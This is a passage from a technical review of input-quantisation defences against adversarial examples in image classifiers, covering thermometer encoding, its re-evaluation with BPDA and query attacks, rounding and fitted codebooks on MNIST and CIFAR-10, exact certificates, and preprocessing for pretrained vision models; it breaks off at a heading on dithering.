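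For a linear classifier with weights of equal size to withstand an attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (a distance of 1.74), the formula implies that noise training would have to reduce its error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 to below about 10⁻⁶⁷. That rate is too low to measure with any practical number of noisy pictures. Networks do not come near it in practice. One that Ford and colleagues trained on noise with σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training pictures but only 77.5% on noisy test pictures.

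The staircase increases the effect of a given amount of noise. In the earlier linear model, where weights have average size m, noise of ±16/255 typically shifts the score of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 2m. If the two-step staircase is applied first, the same noise becomes about 193 jumps of half the brightness range, and the typical shift rises to about 7m, so the network trains on noise that is about three and a half times as strong. The attack gets no stronger in this model, because rounding leaves its total effect at about 96m.

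The soft-quantisation network may have gained some robustness from this advantage. But 7m is still far from 96m, and a trainer could get the same effect without a staircase by adding three and a half times as much noise to the pictures.

Noise has turned out to be more useful as a starting point for the attacks used in training. Zheng and colleagues had suggested improving their method by adding FGSM images to the training data. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter found that adversarial training with FGSM makes networks robust, even without a quantiser, if each attack starts from a random point. Earlier attempts without the random start had failed, and the new method took no more computation in practice than ordinary training.

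Training time has also become much less of an obstacle to full adversarial training on small images. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PGD in about 50 minutes on 2025 hardware (100 passes through the data at 30 seconds each). The soft-quantisation network, which had a different architecture, took nine hours on an older card in 2018.

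## Thermometer and one-hot encodings

A rounded pixel is still a single number, which the network's first layer multiplies by a single weight. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy et al., 2018) proposed replacing each pixel with a row of bits, so that different brightness levels use different weights. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had earlier blamed adversarial examples on networks being too close to linear in their inputs, and the encoding was meant to break that linearity.

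More strongly curved activation functions inside the network would also make it less linear. Goodfellow had found in earlier experiments that such units resist attacks better, but they are hard to train and reduce accuracy on clean images. Adding a non-linear step before the network looked easier, and PixelRNN, an image-generating model, had already shown that networks can work well with pixels written as one-hot codes.

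### Two ways to write 0.66

Both codes divide the range from 0 to 1 into k equal levels. With ten levels, 0.66 falls in the seventh, which runs from 0.6 to 0.7. A one-hot code has a single 1, at the position of that level. A thermometer code has a 1 for every threshold the value has reached.

| Value | One-hot code | Thermometer code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0100000000 | 1000000000 |
| 0.66 | 0000001000 | 1111110000 |
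| 0.92 | 0000000001 | 1111111110 |

A 2017 workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* swaps the ones and zeros in the thermometer code, which does not change what a network can learn from it.

If a first-layer neuron gives the ten bits the weights w₁ to w₁₀, the one-hot code for 0.66 contributes w₇ and the thermometer code contributes w₁ + … + w₆. With either code, the weights can give each level any contribution. For example, the contribution could stay constant between 0 and 0.5 and change sharply above that. An ordinary pixel value's contribution has to change in proportion to the brightness.

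Unlike one-hot codes, thermometer codes place neighbouring levels closer together than distant ones. Any two different one-hot codes differ in exactly two bits and are √2 apart, so 0.66 is as far from 0.75 as from 0.05. Thermometer codes for levels m apart differ in m bits and are √m apart, so the network doesn't have to learn from scratch that similar brightnesses belong together. Ordinary binary numbers, like one-hot codes, lack this property, since going from 127 to 128 flips all eight bits.

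With k levels, the first layer needs k times as many weights. A layer with 16 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, grows from 432 weights to 6,912 with 16 levels. Buckman's group put the increase for the whole network at 0.08% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and argued that it was too small to explain the robustness they measured.

Unlike rounding, the encoding changes the network even when it discards no information, as with 256 levels and an 8-bit image. But an attacker can still change a pixel's code by pushing its value across a threshold. With the 16 levels used in most of the experiments, nearly all pixel values are close enough to a threshold for this to work if they are evenly spread, as with rounding.

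### Logit-space projected gradient ascent

PGD cannot pass a gradient from the bits back to the pixel. The gradient of the loss with respect to the bits does exist, however, and Buckman's group designed two attacks that use it. Discrete gradient ascent moves every pixel, at each step, straight to the reachable level that the gradient marks as most harmful. Logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA) moves gradually between levels. It was the stronger attack in every case they tried, so they used it for all their results on encoded networks:

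1. For each pixel, list the levels within the budget. Give each of them a random score, or logit, and give every other level a logit of minus infinity.
2. Divide the logits by a temperature and turn them into probabilities with a softmax.
3. Average the codes of the levels, weighted by these probabilities, and run the network on the resulting soft codes.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, and move the logits in the direction that raises the loss.
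5. Lower the temperature, so that the probabilities concentrate on fewer levels, and return to step 2.
6. After the last step, give each pixel the hard code of the level with the highest logit.

With a budget of 0.05, the attacker can move the pixel at 0.66 to any value from 0.61 to 0.71, a range that spans parts of the seventh and eighth levels. If the eighth level has a probability of 0.3, the soft thermometer code is six ones, then 0.3, then three zeros. If a larger seventh bit would raise the loss, the attack raises the logit of the eighth level, and the pixel may end up as 1111111000.

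The workshop version describes a decaying temperature in step 5, but its formula multiplies the temperature by 1.2 each time, which would spread the probabilities out instead of sharpening them. This is probably a notation error.

For adversarial training, Buckman's group ran LS-PGA against the current network at every update, with 7 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, and trained on the resulting hard codes.

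### The claimed results

Buckman and colleagues claimed to have raised the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%. The workshop version gives these results at a budget of 0.031, with 16 levels for the rounded and encoded inputs:

| Training | Input | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | Seven-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary pixels | 94.29% | 46.15% | 1.66% |
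| Clean | Rounded pixels | 93.49% | 43.89% | 3.57% |
| Clean | One-hot | 93.26% | 52.07% | 53.11% |
| Clean | Thermometer | 94.22% | 48.50% | 50.50% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary pixels | 87.67% | 59.7% | 41.78% |
| Adversarial | Rounded pixels | 85.75% | 53.53% | 42.09% |
| Adversarial | One-hot | 88.67% | 67.83% or more | 67.83% |
| Adversarial | Thermometer | 89.88% | 80.96% | 79.16% |

The one-step figure for the adversarially trained one-hot network is 68.76%. The 50.00% in the headline claim is the result Mądry's group published, while Buckman's group got 41.78% when they repeated that training.

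On SVHN, adversarial training with the thermometer code kept 94.77% accuracy at a budget of 0.047, compared with 59.63% for ordinary pixels. The gain on MNIST was much smaller. With 16 levels, the best encoded network reached 94.30%, compared with 94.23% for plain rounding. The best encoded network overall used 64 levels and reached 94.62%. Without adversarial training, every network's accuracy fell to zero, whatever its input format.

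In the CIFAR-10 table, the seven-step attack did slightly less damage than the one-step attack against the clean-trained encoded networks. This is a warning sign, because extra steps should make the attack stronger, as they do with ordinary pixels, where accuracy falls from 46.15% under one step to 1.66% under seven.

Transferred attacks gave a second warning. Buckman's group also computed adversarial images on an adversarially trained network with ordinary pixels, then showed them to adversarially trained thermometer networks with different numbers of levels:

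| Levels | Clean accuracy | White-box LS-PGA | Transferred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.47% | 61.88% | 72.96% |
| 8 | 85.17% | 67.23% | 71.11% |
| 16 | 89.88% | 79.16% | 67.96% |
| 32 | 90.30% | 72.91% | 59.32% |
| 64 | 89.95% | 69.37% | 51.82% |

A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, including submit transferred images, so the headline network's robust accuracy was at most 67.96%. Images computed on a one-hot network lowered that limit to 67.43%. With 64 levels, the network's accuracy on the transferred images was barely above Mądry's 50%.

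The gap was widest on SVHN, where accuracy was 48.67% on transferred images and 94.77% under LS-PGA. Some of it may not come from the encoding, because the adversarially trained network with ordinary pixels was also less accurate on transferred images (46.77%) than under the white-box attack (59.63%).

### The re-evaluation with BPDA

Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding with BPDA. For bit k of l, their stand-in for the backward pass is

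g(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Their paper says that taking the floor of g gives the thermometer code, but the floor is zero everywhere because x − k/l is always below 1. For 0.66 and ten levels, g is 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. Taking the ceiling of these values gives the correct code, 1111110000.

The slope of g is 1 for every bit that is on and 0 for every bit that is off, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the gradients for the first six bits. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker can change only the seventh bit, whose gradient is missing from that sum. The stand-in as printed is therefore only a rough approximation, and a better one might make the attack stronger. The code that Athalye's group ran may differ from the printed formula.

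Even so, BPDA reduced the clean-trained network's accuracy to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, where LS-PGA had left it at about 50%.

Athalye's group first reproduced the adversarially trained network's claimed 80% accuracy under LS-PGA. BPDA then reduced accuracy to 30%, or to 20% in another version of their paper. Both are well below the 47% they measured for adversarial training without the encoding.

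*NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) provides a check on the lower figure. It reports that BPDA fooled the network released by Athalye's group on 76.1% of the pictures that the network had classified correctly. The network's clean accuracy was 88.5%, so its accuracy under attack was about 21%.

Their own attack, NATTACK, did better using only the network's outputs. It draws 300 random perturbations that are within the budget but large enough to cross thresholds, and measures how close each one comes to fooling the network. It then shifts the centre of the distribution towards the more harmful ones, and repeats the process up to 600 times.

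NATTACK succeeded against the thermometer network on 91.2% of the pictures, leaving it with about 8% accuracy. Against Mądry's network, which has no encoding, the attack succeeded on 47.9%, leaving about 45% accuracy.

Other query attacks gave very different results. ZOO, which estimates gradients from tiny changes to the input, fooled an undefended network on 99.3% of pictures but never fooled either thermometer network. Another attack fooled the adversarially trained thermometer network on 42.3% of pictures. That rose to 90.9% after Li and colleagues changed how the attack clipped its samples, represented them and scaled their losses.

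### Why training against LS-PGA fell short

Adversarial training corrects only the mistakes that its attack finds. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the thermometer network had been trained against a comparatively weak attack and so could not adapt to a stronger one. Networks trained on FGSM images had failed against PGD in the same way.

The soft codes probably explain much of the weakness. LS-PGA takes its gradients at codes where a bit can be 0.3, but the network trains only on bits that are exactly 0 or 1. Training does not force the gradient at a soft code to point towards a harmful hard code. The network can therefore lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by making LS-PGA search in the wrong direction. PGD on ordinary pixels avoids this mismatch because its intermediate images are inputs the network could receive.

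Training against LS-PGA raised accuracy under BPDA from zero to between 20% and 30%. A fairer test of the encoding would compare networks with and without it, all trained against BPDA, but neither group appears to have reported one.

The workshop version also reports that, on MNIST, the encoded networks resisted LS-PGA up to the budget of 0.3 used in training. Their accuracy collapsed as soon as the attacker exceeded that budget, while the network with ordinary pixels kept some of its accuracy.

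Carlini (2018) said in a conference talk that the attackers had reproduced the original claims and shown their results to the defences' creators. Athalye et al. thank Aurko Roy, who helped create the encoding, for discussing the defence. Buckman's group does not seem to have published a reply, and the pages for its paper on the Google and conference websites still carry the original claims. *DeepRobust* (2020), a software library of attacks and defences, lists thermometer encoding under gradient masking.

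### Later uses of the encoding

Thermometer codes have found more use for feeding numbers to hardware that works with bits than as a defence. They predate 2018; *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025), on networks built from logic gates, credits them to a 2015 paper by Carneiro and colleagues. *nanoML for Human Activity Recognition* (2025) calls the code the state of the art for weightless networks, which look up stored bit patterns instead of multiplying by weights, and notes that a sensor could produce the bits directly. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025) uses the code for control tasks. In *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026), training estimates gradients by flipping single bits, which works only if similar values have similar codes.

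Designers of these systems choose thresholds for accuracy or cost, and their choices could sometimes help an attacker. *BitLogic* (2026) describes an encoder that places its thresholds so that equal shares of the training pixels fall between them. Most MNIST pixels are black, so with four bits all four thresholds landed at zero, and the code recorded only whether a pixel was brighter than black. This encoder was still more accurate than one with evenly spaced thresholds, but an attacker could switch on all four bits of any black pixel by raising it one brightness step.

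In *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) studied the security of WiSARD, a weightless classifier that gives each class a set of lookup tables. Each table reads a few bits of the thermometer code and votes for its class if it stored the same pattern during training. WiSARD picks the class with the most votes.

This structure can be used to prove that some inputs are robust. An attacker can change only the bits whose thresholds lie within ε of the input's values. If those bits feed q of the table positions, each position can take one vote from the winning class and give one to a rival, so the prediction cannot change if the winner leads by more than 2q votes. For example, an attacker who can affect three positions cannot overturn a lead of seven.

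With finer codes, a small perturbation can cross more thresholds. On MNIST, Coutinho and colleagues changed only the number of bits per pixel and found that finer codes could make attacks succeed much more often with little change in clean accuracy. Because their classifier, WiSARD, has no gradients, they used a search guided by its scores, as well as attacks transferred from a differentiable copy. They also tested detectors of malicious network traffic and found that small changes to the inputs made the detectors label many network attacks as normal, even where overall accuracy stayed high.

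## Which data let rounding protect a classifier

Rounding protects classifiers of handwritten digits but does very little for classifiers of photographs. The most detailed evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who put rounding layers in front of classifiers for five sets of images. In an early version of the work, *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Data-Specific Discretization* (2018), they reported useful gains on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but in the version published in 2019 they concluded that rounding alone is unlikely to make a fragile network robust on any but the simplest data.

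For each image dataset, they took one ordinary and one adversarially trained network and tested both, unchanged, behind the rounding layer. Then, except on ImageNet, they retrained both on rounded images, again using adversarial training for the second. The attack was BPDA with the softmax-weighted stand-in described earlier.

### Evenly spaced levels

The table gives results for evenly spaced levels, where 256 levels means no rounding. The attack took 100 steps on MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10.

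| Data and network | Budget | Levels | Clean | Robust | Clean, retrained | Robust, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 256 | 99.17% | 0.00% | – | – |
| | | 2 | 98.76% | 75.39% | 99.09% | 80.91% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.3 | 256 | 98.40% | 92.72% | – | – |
| | | 2 | 98.18% | 97.32% | 98.49% | 92.89% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2/255 | 256 | 95.01% | 4.20% | – | – |
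| | | 32 | 94.40% | 4.51% | 94.81% | 6.10% |
| | | 16 | 92.71% | 6.72% | 94.22% | 13.84% |
| | | 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% | 92.27% | 28.13% |
| | | 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% | 80.38% | 46.44% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 256 | 87.25% | 45.50% | – | – |
| | | 16 | 87.09% | 47.11% | 87.65% | 47.18% |
| | | 8 | 86.51% | 46.80% | 87.24% | 46.89% |
| | | 2 | 74.59% | 34.30% | 78.35% | 38.32% |

The 8/255 in the last group is inferred from that network's clean and robust accuracies without rounding, which almost match the 87.3% and 45.8% that Mądry's group measured at that budget.

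On MNIST, two-level rounding raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.39%, without retraining and with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, eight-level rounding raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack only from 4.20% to 9.12%, although the perturbation budget was 38 times smaller than on MNIST. It also lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

Retraining on rounded clean images improved accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. With eight levels, the network became more robust: the share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack rose from 11% to 30%. With two levels, that share rose only from 47% to 58%, and most of the improvement came from clean accuracy, which more than doubled after retraining.

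The retrained two-level network's 46.44% accuracy under attack is close to what adversarial training achieves, but the perturbation budget was only a quarter as large and the network's clean accuracy is lower. The 46.44% is also an upper estimate, because it comes from a single kind of attack.

Rounding to 32 levels gave the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network its best accuracy under attack, 47.20%, a gain of 1.7 points. Rounding to two levels lowered it by 11 points. The gain is small enough that it could easily come from a weakness in the attack, since AutoAttack lowered a similar network's accuracy by three points.

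The adversarially trained MNIST network gained more from rounding, but the gain disappeared when Chen's group repeated the adversarial training on rounded digits. The attack may have been less effective against the network that had never seen rounded images, or networks may already learn to round digits during adversarial training. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports experimental evidence that adversarially trained networks learn thresholding filters by themselves.

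The results on the other data sets fall between those on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the perturbation budgets differ, so only comparisons within each set are meaningful. On Fashion-MNIST, rounding to two levels raised an ordinary network's robust accuracy from 0% to 38.07% but cut its clean accuracy from 91.18% to 77.18%. Retraining raised robust accuracy to 41.41% and clean accuracy to 86.44%. On a set of German traffic signs, eight levels raised robust accuracy from 7.83% to 18.28%, and retraining added only 0.2 points. On ImageNet, eight levels raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 5.2% to 12.9%, a large relative gain that still leaves most images open to attack.

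### Where the pixel values lie

MNIST pixel values form two tight clusters. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82% of them are near 0 and 8% are near 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can therefore flip the rounded values of only about 47 of the 784 pixels in the median digit. If pixel values were evenly spread, the attacker could flip 470.

CIFAR-10 has no such clusters. Chen and colleagues counted about 4 million distinct colours in its training images. For each colour, they counted the training pixels within 8 brightness steps of it in every channel. The most crowded colour had 1,567,080 such neighbours, about 3% of all the pixels, while many others had only hundreds or a few thousand. The crowded colours lie along the line of greys, where red, green and blue are equal, and the density thins out gradually on either side, leaving no empty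 gaps in which to put thresholds.

Schmidt and colleagues proved how much such gaps can help, using an artificial classification problem. Each input is a row of values, each either 1 or −1, and each class has a typical row. Each value in an input matches the corresponding value in its class's row with a probability slightly above one half. A linear classifier can learn from a single example to separate the two classes with an error of at most 1%. It needs far more examples to withstand an attack, and no linear classifier can withstand perturbations above a certain small size.

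Thresholding at zero restores every attacked value to its original 1 or −1, as long as the perturbation budget is below 1, which is half the distance between the two values. The classifier learned from one example then has the same error with or without the attack.

Schmidt's group tried the idea on real images by replacing a network's first layer with two fixed filters, max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)). Both output zero for a black pixel, even after an attacker has raised it by ε. A network with these filters and no adversarial training came close to the best robustness known at the time on MNIST for ε = 0.1, but the filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

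Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed the pixel values but kept the classification task the same. They used a method by Wong and Kolter that proves an upper limit on a network's error under attack. The limit was 37.70% on the original MNIST digits and 3.00% after they rounded the images to black and white.

They also pushed CIFAR-10 values towards the ends of the brightness range with the function

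x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

With p = 2 the image stays the same, and larger values of p increase the contrast. With p = 16, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.91. Adversarially trained networks kept 43.2% accuracy against perturbations of 8/255 on the original images and 79.7% on images with p = 16, while their clean accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. On Fashion-MNIST, an edge detector that turned the clothes into line drawings also raised robust accuracy, from 65.3% to 86.6%.

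Ding's attacker changed the images after the contrast had been increased, so these results do not mean that a defender can gain 36 points by putting a contrast filter in front of a classifier. An attacker who acts before a filter with p = 16 can raise a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.53, which the filter then raises to 0.85. The experiment shows that data with extreme values are easier to defend, but a layer applied after the attack cannot give data that advantage.

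Kim and colleagues tested rounding on inputs that already contained only zeros and ones. With the rounding layer, the classifier kept exactly its clean accuracy under perturbations up to ε = 0.3. They attribute this to the rounding step, not to any robustness the model had learned.

The distance of pixel values from the rounding thresholds matters more than the distance between classes. Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of black-and-white digits until the classes were as close together as in a blurred version of MNIST. Robustness was 98.5% for the low-contrast digits and 89.6% for the blurred ones. The low-contrast pixels had values of 0.105 and 0.895, so they were 0.395 away from a threshold at 0.5, and an attacker with a budget of 0.3 could not push them across it. Blurring creates intermediate greys, which can be close enough to the threshold for the attacker to do so.

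### Codebooks fitted to the data

Evenly spaced levels don't depend on how the pixel values are distributed, so Chen and colleagues also fitted the levels to the training images. For colour images, they replaced each pixel with the nearest colour in a list called a codebook, and they built codebooks in two ways.

The density method picks the most common colour in the training images and then deletes every pixel within a distance r of it. It repeats this on the remaining pixels until it has k colours. Any two of these colours are therefore more than r apart. On MNIST, with k = 2 and r = 0.6, the colours are black and nearly white. The results match those for evenly spaced levels, at 75.35% without retraining and 80.91% with it.

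The k-medoids method starts with k randomly chosen pixels as its codes. It swaps a code for another pixel whenever this lowers the total distance between the pixels and their nearest codes. The resulting codes represent the images well, but the method doesn't force them to be far apart.

Neither method beat even spacing on CIFAR-10. The table compares ordinary networks after retraining, at a perturbation size of 2/255. Even spacing with L levels per channel gives L³ colours.

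| Codebook | Colours | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density method | 5 | 79.90% | 46.00% |
| Evenly spaced, 2 levels | 8 | 80.38% | 46.44% |
| Density method | 10 | 81.60% | 43.40% |
| Density method | 50 | 89.70% | 37.10% |
| Evenly spaced, 8 levels | 512 | 92.27% | 28.13% |
| Density method | 100 | 92.80% | 23.90% |
| Density method | 500 | 93.53% | 19.81% |
| k-medoids | 300 | 93.91% | 17.08% |

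Fitted codebooks need fewer colours for the same clean accuracy, but the attacker's success depends much more on the clean accuracy than on how the colours were chosen. Fitting helped somewhat on ImageNet, where 300 colours from the density method gave 89.3% clean and 34.8% robust accuracy, compared with 88.1% and 30.8% for eight evenly spaced levels. On Fashion-MNIST, an ordinary network reached 51.53% robust accuracy after retraining with k-medoids, compared with 41.75% with the density method. This supports the group's view that a codebook should suit its data.

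The codes in a codebook must be far apart, so that small changes do not move a pixel from one code to another, but they must also represent the images well enough for a network to classify them, and these requirements conflict. With the CIFAR-10 codebook of 300 colours, r was only 16 brightness steps. With 10 colours it was 64, but the ordinary network classified only 42.7% of clean images correctly before retraining. The density method chose its colours along the line of greys, so it represented strongly coloured pixels badly.

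Chen and colleagues illustrate the conflict with images of a single pixel. Suppose the range from 0 to 1 is split into ten equal intervals that alternate between two classes. With two codes, each code covers five intervals, three of one class and two of the other, so no classifier can exceed 60% accuracy. With ten codes, one for each interval, accuracy can reach 100%, but an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can push any pixel into a neighbouring interval.

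In this example, the attacker changes the correct answer as well as the code, so no classifier could be both accurate and robust on such data, with or without rounding. A photograph of a ship, however, still shows a ship after a change of 8/255, so robust classifiers of photographs may exist even though good codebooks do not.

### A guarantee for well-separated clusters

If pixels form tight clusters, rounding provably works. Chen and colleagues describe an idealised way of generating images in which each pixel starts as one of k equally common true codes that are at least Γ apart. Random noise then moves the pixel by at most Γ/8, and larger movements are less likely than smaller ones.

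With enough training pixels, the density method has a high probability of finding one code within ν of each true code. For a very large training set, ν is about σ√(log k), where σ measures the spread of the noise.

An attacker can then move a pixel by a further ε. Its distance from its own code is at most Γ/8 + ε + ν, and its distance from any other code is at least Γ − Γ/8 − ε − ν. It always rounds to its own code if the first is smaller than the second, which means

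ε < 3Γ/8 − ν

The paper assumes that Γ is more than 16ν, so the right-hand side is more than 5ν and rounding removes every attack with a budget up to 5ν. Chen and colleagues describe this as a fivefold gain in robustness, because the network behind the layer needs to tolerate only the error of ν in the codes. The factor of five comes from the assumed separation, so the gain is larger if the clusters are further apart relative to ν.

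The network receives the same rounded image with and without the attack, so the guarantee depends on the data, not on how the network behaves under attack. For codes at 0 and 1, it covers perturbations of up to almost 0.375 per pixel, but only if every pixel lies within 0.125 of black or white. The median MNIST digit has about 47 grey pixels that break this condition, and CIFAR-10 images do not come close to meeting it.

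### Checking every reachable image

Real digits need a separate check for each image. Chen and colleagues call theirs a certificate, because it gives a proof that holds against any attack within the budget:

1. For each pixel, list every code it could round to after a change of at most ε, using the distance test described earlier.
2. Form every combination of these codes, one for each pixel.
3. Run the network on all the combinations. If it classifies every one correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image.

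An image with three borderline pixels, for example, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The number doubles with each additional borderline pixel, so the group skipped images with more than a set number of combinations, between 2²⁵ (about 34 million) and 2³⁰ (about a billion). They ran the check on all 10,000 MNIST test images with a two-code layer:

| Budget | Proved robust | Found to fail | Too costly to check |
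|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.1 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.2 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.25 | 10.37% | 0.15% | 89.48% |
| 0.3 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

The 96.43% at ε = 0.1 was better than the 94.18% that Kolter and Wong had proved with a much more complicated method. The 98.1% at a budget of zero matches the adversarially trained network, so the certificate reflects both rounding and adversarial training.

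At ε = 0.3, the proof covers only 4.31% of the images. Nearly every image that the group could check passed, but those images have the fewest borderline pixels, so they are weak evidence about the rest. The true robust accuracy lies between the 4.31% proved and the 97.24% that survived the attack. Closing the gap by enumeration is impractical because a digit with 47 borderline pixels has about 140 trillion combinations, which would take more than four years to check at a million per second.

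The paper also extends the certificate from the test images to all digits of the same kind, with 99% confidence, but its formula contains a mistake. For 10,000 images, the inequality it uses allows for a sampling error of 1.52 percentage points, which should be subtracted from the proved share. The paper instead multiplies that share by 1 − 0.0152. The mistake hardly matters at ε = 0.1, where the result should be 94.91% instead of 94.97%, but at ε = 0.3 it should be 2.79% instead of 4.24%.

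A proof of robustness at a large budget can also be less useful than it sounds, because a perturbation within that budget may change what the image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed MNIST digits until people read them as different digits. Within a budget of 0.3, they succeeded with 21% of the digits automatically and 26% by hand. Within 0.4, they succeeded with 37% and 88%.

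A network with a proved accuracy of at least 87% at ε = 0.4 agreed with people on only 63% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-altered ones, because it kept giving the original label.

Rounding can make a classifier miss changes that alter the correct label. An attacker can add a grey stroke with brightness 0.45, which people see clearly but a threshold at 0.5 erases. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows pairs of digits that people label differently but that become identical when rounded to black and white. A classifier behind the rounding layer has to give both digits the same label, so it gets at least one wrong. At ε = 0.3, some of the robustness that rounding gives on MNIST is therefore insensitivity to changes that should affect the classifier's answer.

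### Proofs for other kinds of input

Checking every combination of rounded input values works well when there are few inputs. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) applies this method to networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and learns from a table of recommended actions. Rounding the inputs to the values in that table leaves 860,672 possible combinations.

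The larger of the two networks took 0.87 seconds to process every possible rounded input on one processor core, while a standard verification program needed 171 seconds to check a single safety rule. The result is also exact, because the check runs the real network, including any errors in its arithmetic. An attacker may still be able to change the advice, since a sensor reading near a threshold can round either way, but the designers can find out beforehand all the advice the network could give.

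For images, a solver can search the combinations without listing them. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, verified networks whose weights and activations take only two values, apart from weights set to zero. They translated each network and the attacker's options into logical conditions. A solver either finds an image that fools the network or proves that none exists. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this was 338 to 2,441 times faster than exact verification of conventional networks with the same architecture, and the accuracy it proved was similar in most cases.

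Their rounding layer has levels 2ε apart, too close to give any protection. It simplifies the proof by leaving about two possible values for each pixel. Robustness has to come from training, and the group found that standard PGD training was not enough to make these networks provably robust.

*Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) adds random noise before rounding, which allows a different kind of proof. Without noise, moving a pixel from 0.49 to 0.52 flips it from black to white. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, the same move raises its chance of becoming white only from 48% to 54%. If an attacker can change the probabilities of the rounded images only slightly, no classifier's accuracy can change much, which gives a lower bound on accuracy under any attack. But the small differences add up over thousands of pixels,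 so a useful bound needs a lot of noise, and noise lowers accuracy on clean images.

### What the number of reachable images proves

Chen and colleagues explain the failure on CIFAR-10 mainly by the counting argument described earlier, in which a fragile network probably mislabels at least one of the rounded images an attacker can produce. The median MNIST digit has about 2⁴⁷ such images (they report 47, which is the exponent). For the median CIFAR-10 image and a codebook of 300 colours, the number is about 300²⁷⁶, or 10⁶⁸⁴, as if each of the 1,024 pixels could become any of four or five colours. They extend the argument to thermometer encoding, which also sorts pixels into levels.

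A large number of possible perturbed images does not prove that a network is vulnerable. Without rounding, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can turn a CIFAR-10 image into as many as 17³⁰⁷² different 8-bit images, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, yet adversarially trained networks still classify almost half of the test images correctly under the strongest attacks available.

A classifier can be vulnerable even when an attacker can flip few of an image's rounded values. If CIFAR-10 values were evenly spread, an attacker with a budget of 2/255 could flip only about 48 of an image's 3,072 values under two-level rounding, almost the same number as in the median MNIST digit. But the retrained CIFAR-10 network lost 34 points to the attack, while the retrained MNIST network lost 18 at its own budget. The number of flippable values mostly determines how much computation a proof of safety would take, whereas an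 attack's success depends on how the network labels the reachable images.

An argument about fragile networks doesn't cover retraining or adversarial training, because both can change those labels. In practice, retraining on clean rounded images only partly escapes that argument's conclusion, as the 28.13% for eight levels shows. *Discretization based solutions for secure machine learning against adversarial attacks* similarly reports that rounding to four levels held up against single-step attacks, but that multi-step attacks still succeeded unless the network also had adversarial training.

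Adversarial training on rounded images protects a classifier more, but only on the images used in training. With a codebook of 50 colours, Chen's group reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so a network can correctly label an enormous number of the images an attacker could produce. Robust accuracy on the test images was less than 50%. Chen and colleagues suggest that what the network learns about perturbed versions of one image does not carry over to perturbed versions of another.

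Schmidt and colleagues found the same gap without any rounding. Their network resisted attacks on almost all the CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% of the test images. They argue that robust classification needs more training data than ordinary classification. On MNIST, their thresholding filters greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness.

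## Dithering and rounding in front of pretrained vision models

Researchers have returned to rounding because developers now reuse large vision models without retraining them. One group trains a model on a huge collection of images, and others freeze its weights and attach small task-specific parts. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* that applications as different as classification, depth estimation and image search may then share one network. A perturbation that disrupts this network can disrupt all of these applications.

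Adversarial training would change the shared weights, which takes a lot of compute for a large model and may make it work less well with components that others have built on it. A preprocessing layer in front of the model leaves the weights unchanged. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) describes such preprocessing as the dominant defence for models that combine images and text. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) also put a layer in front, but they train a set of small differentiable filters instead of rounding, because they argue that fixed transformations collapse under adaptive attacks.

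### Floyd–Steinberg dithering

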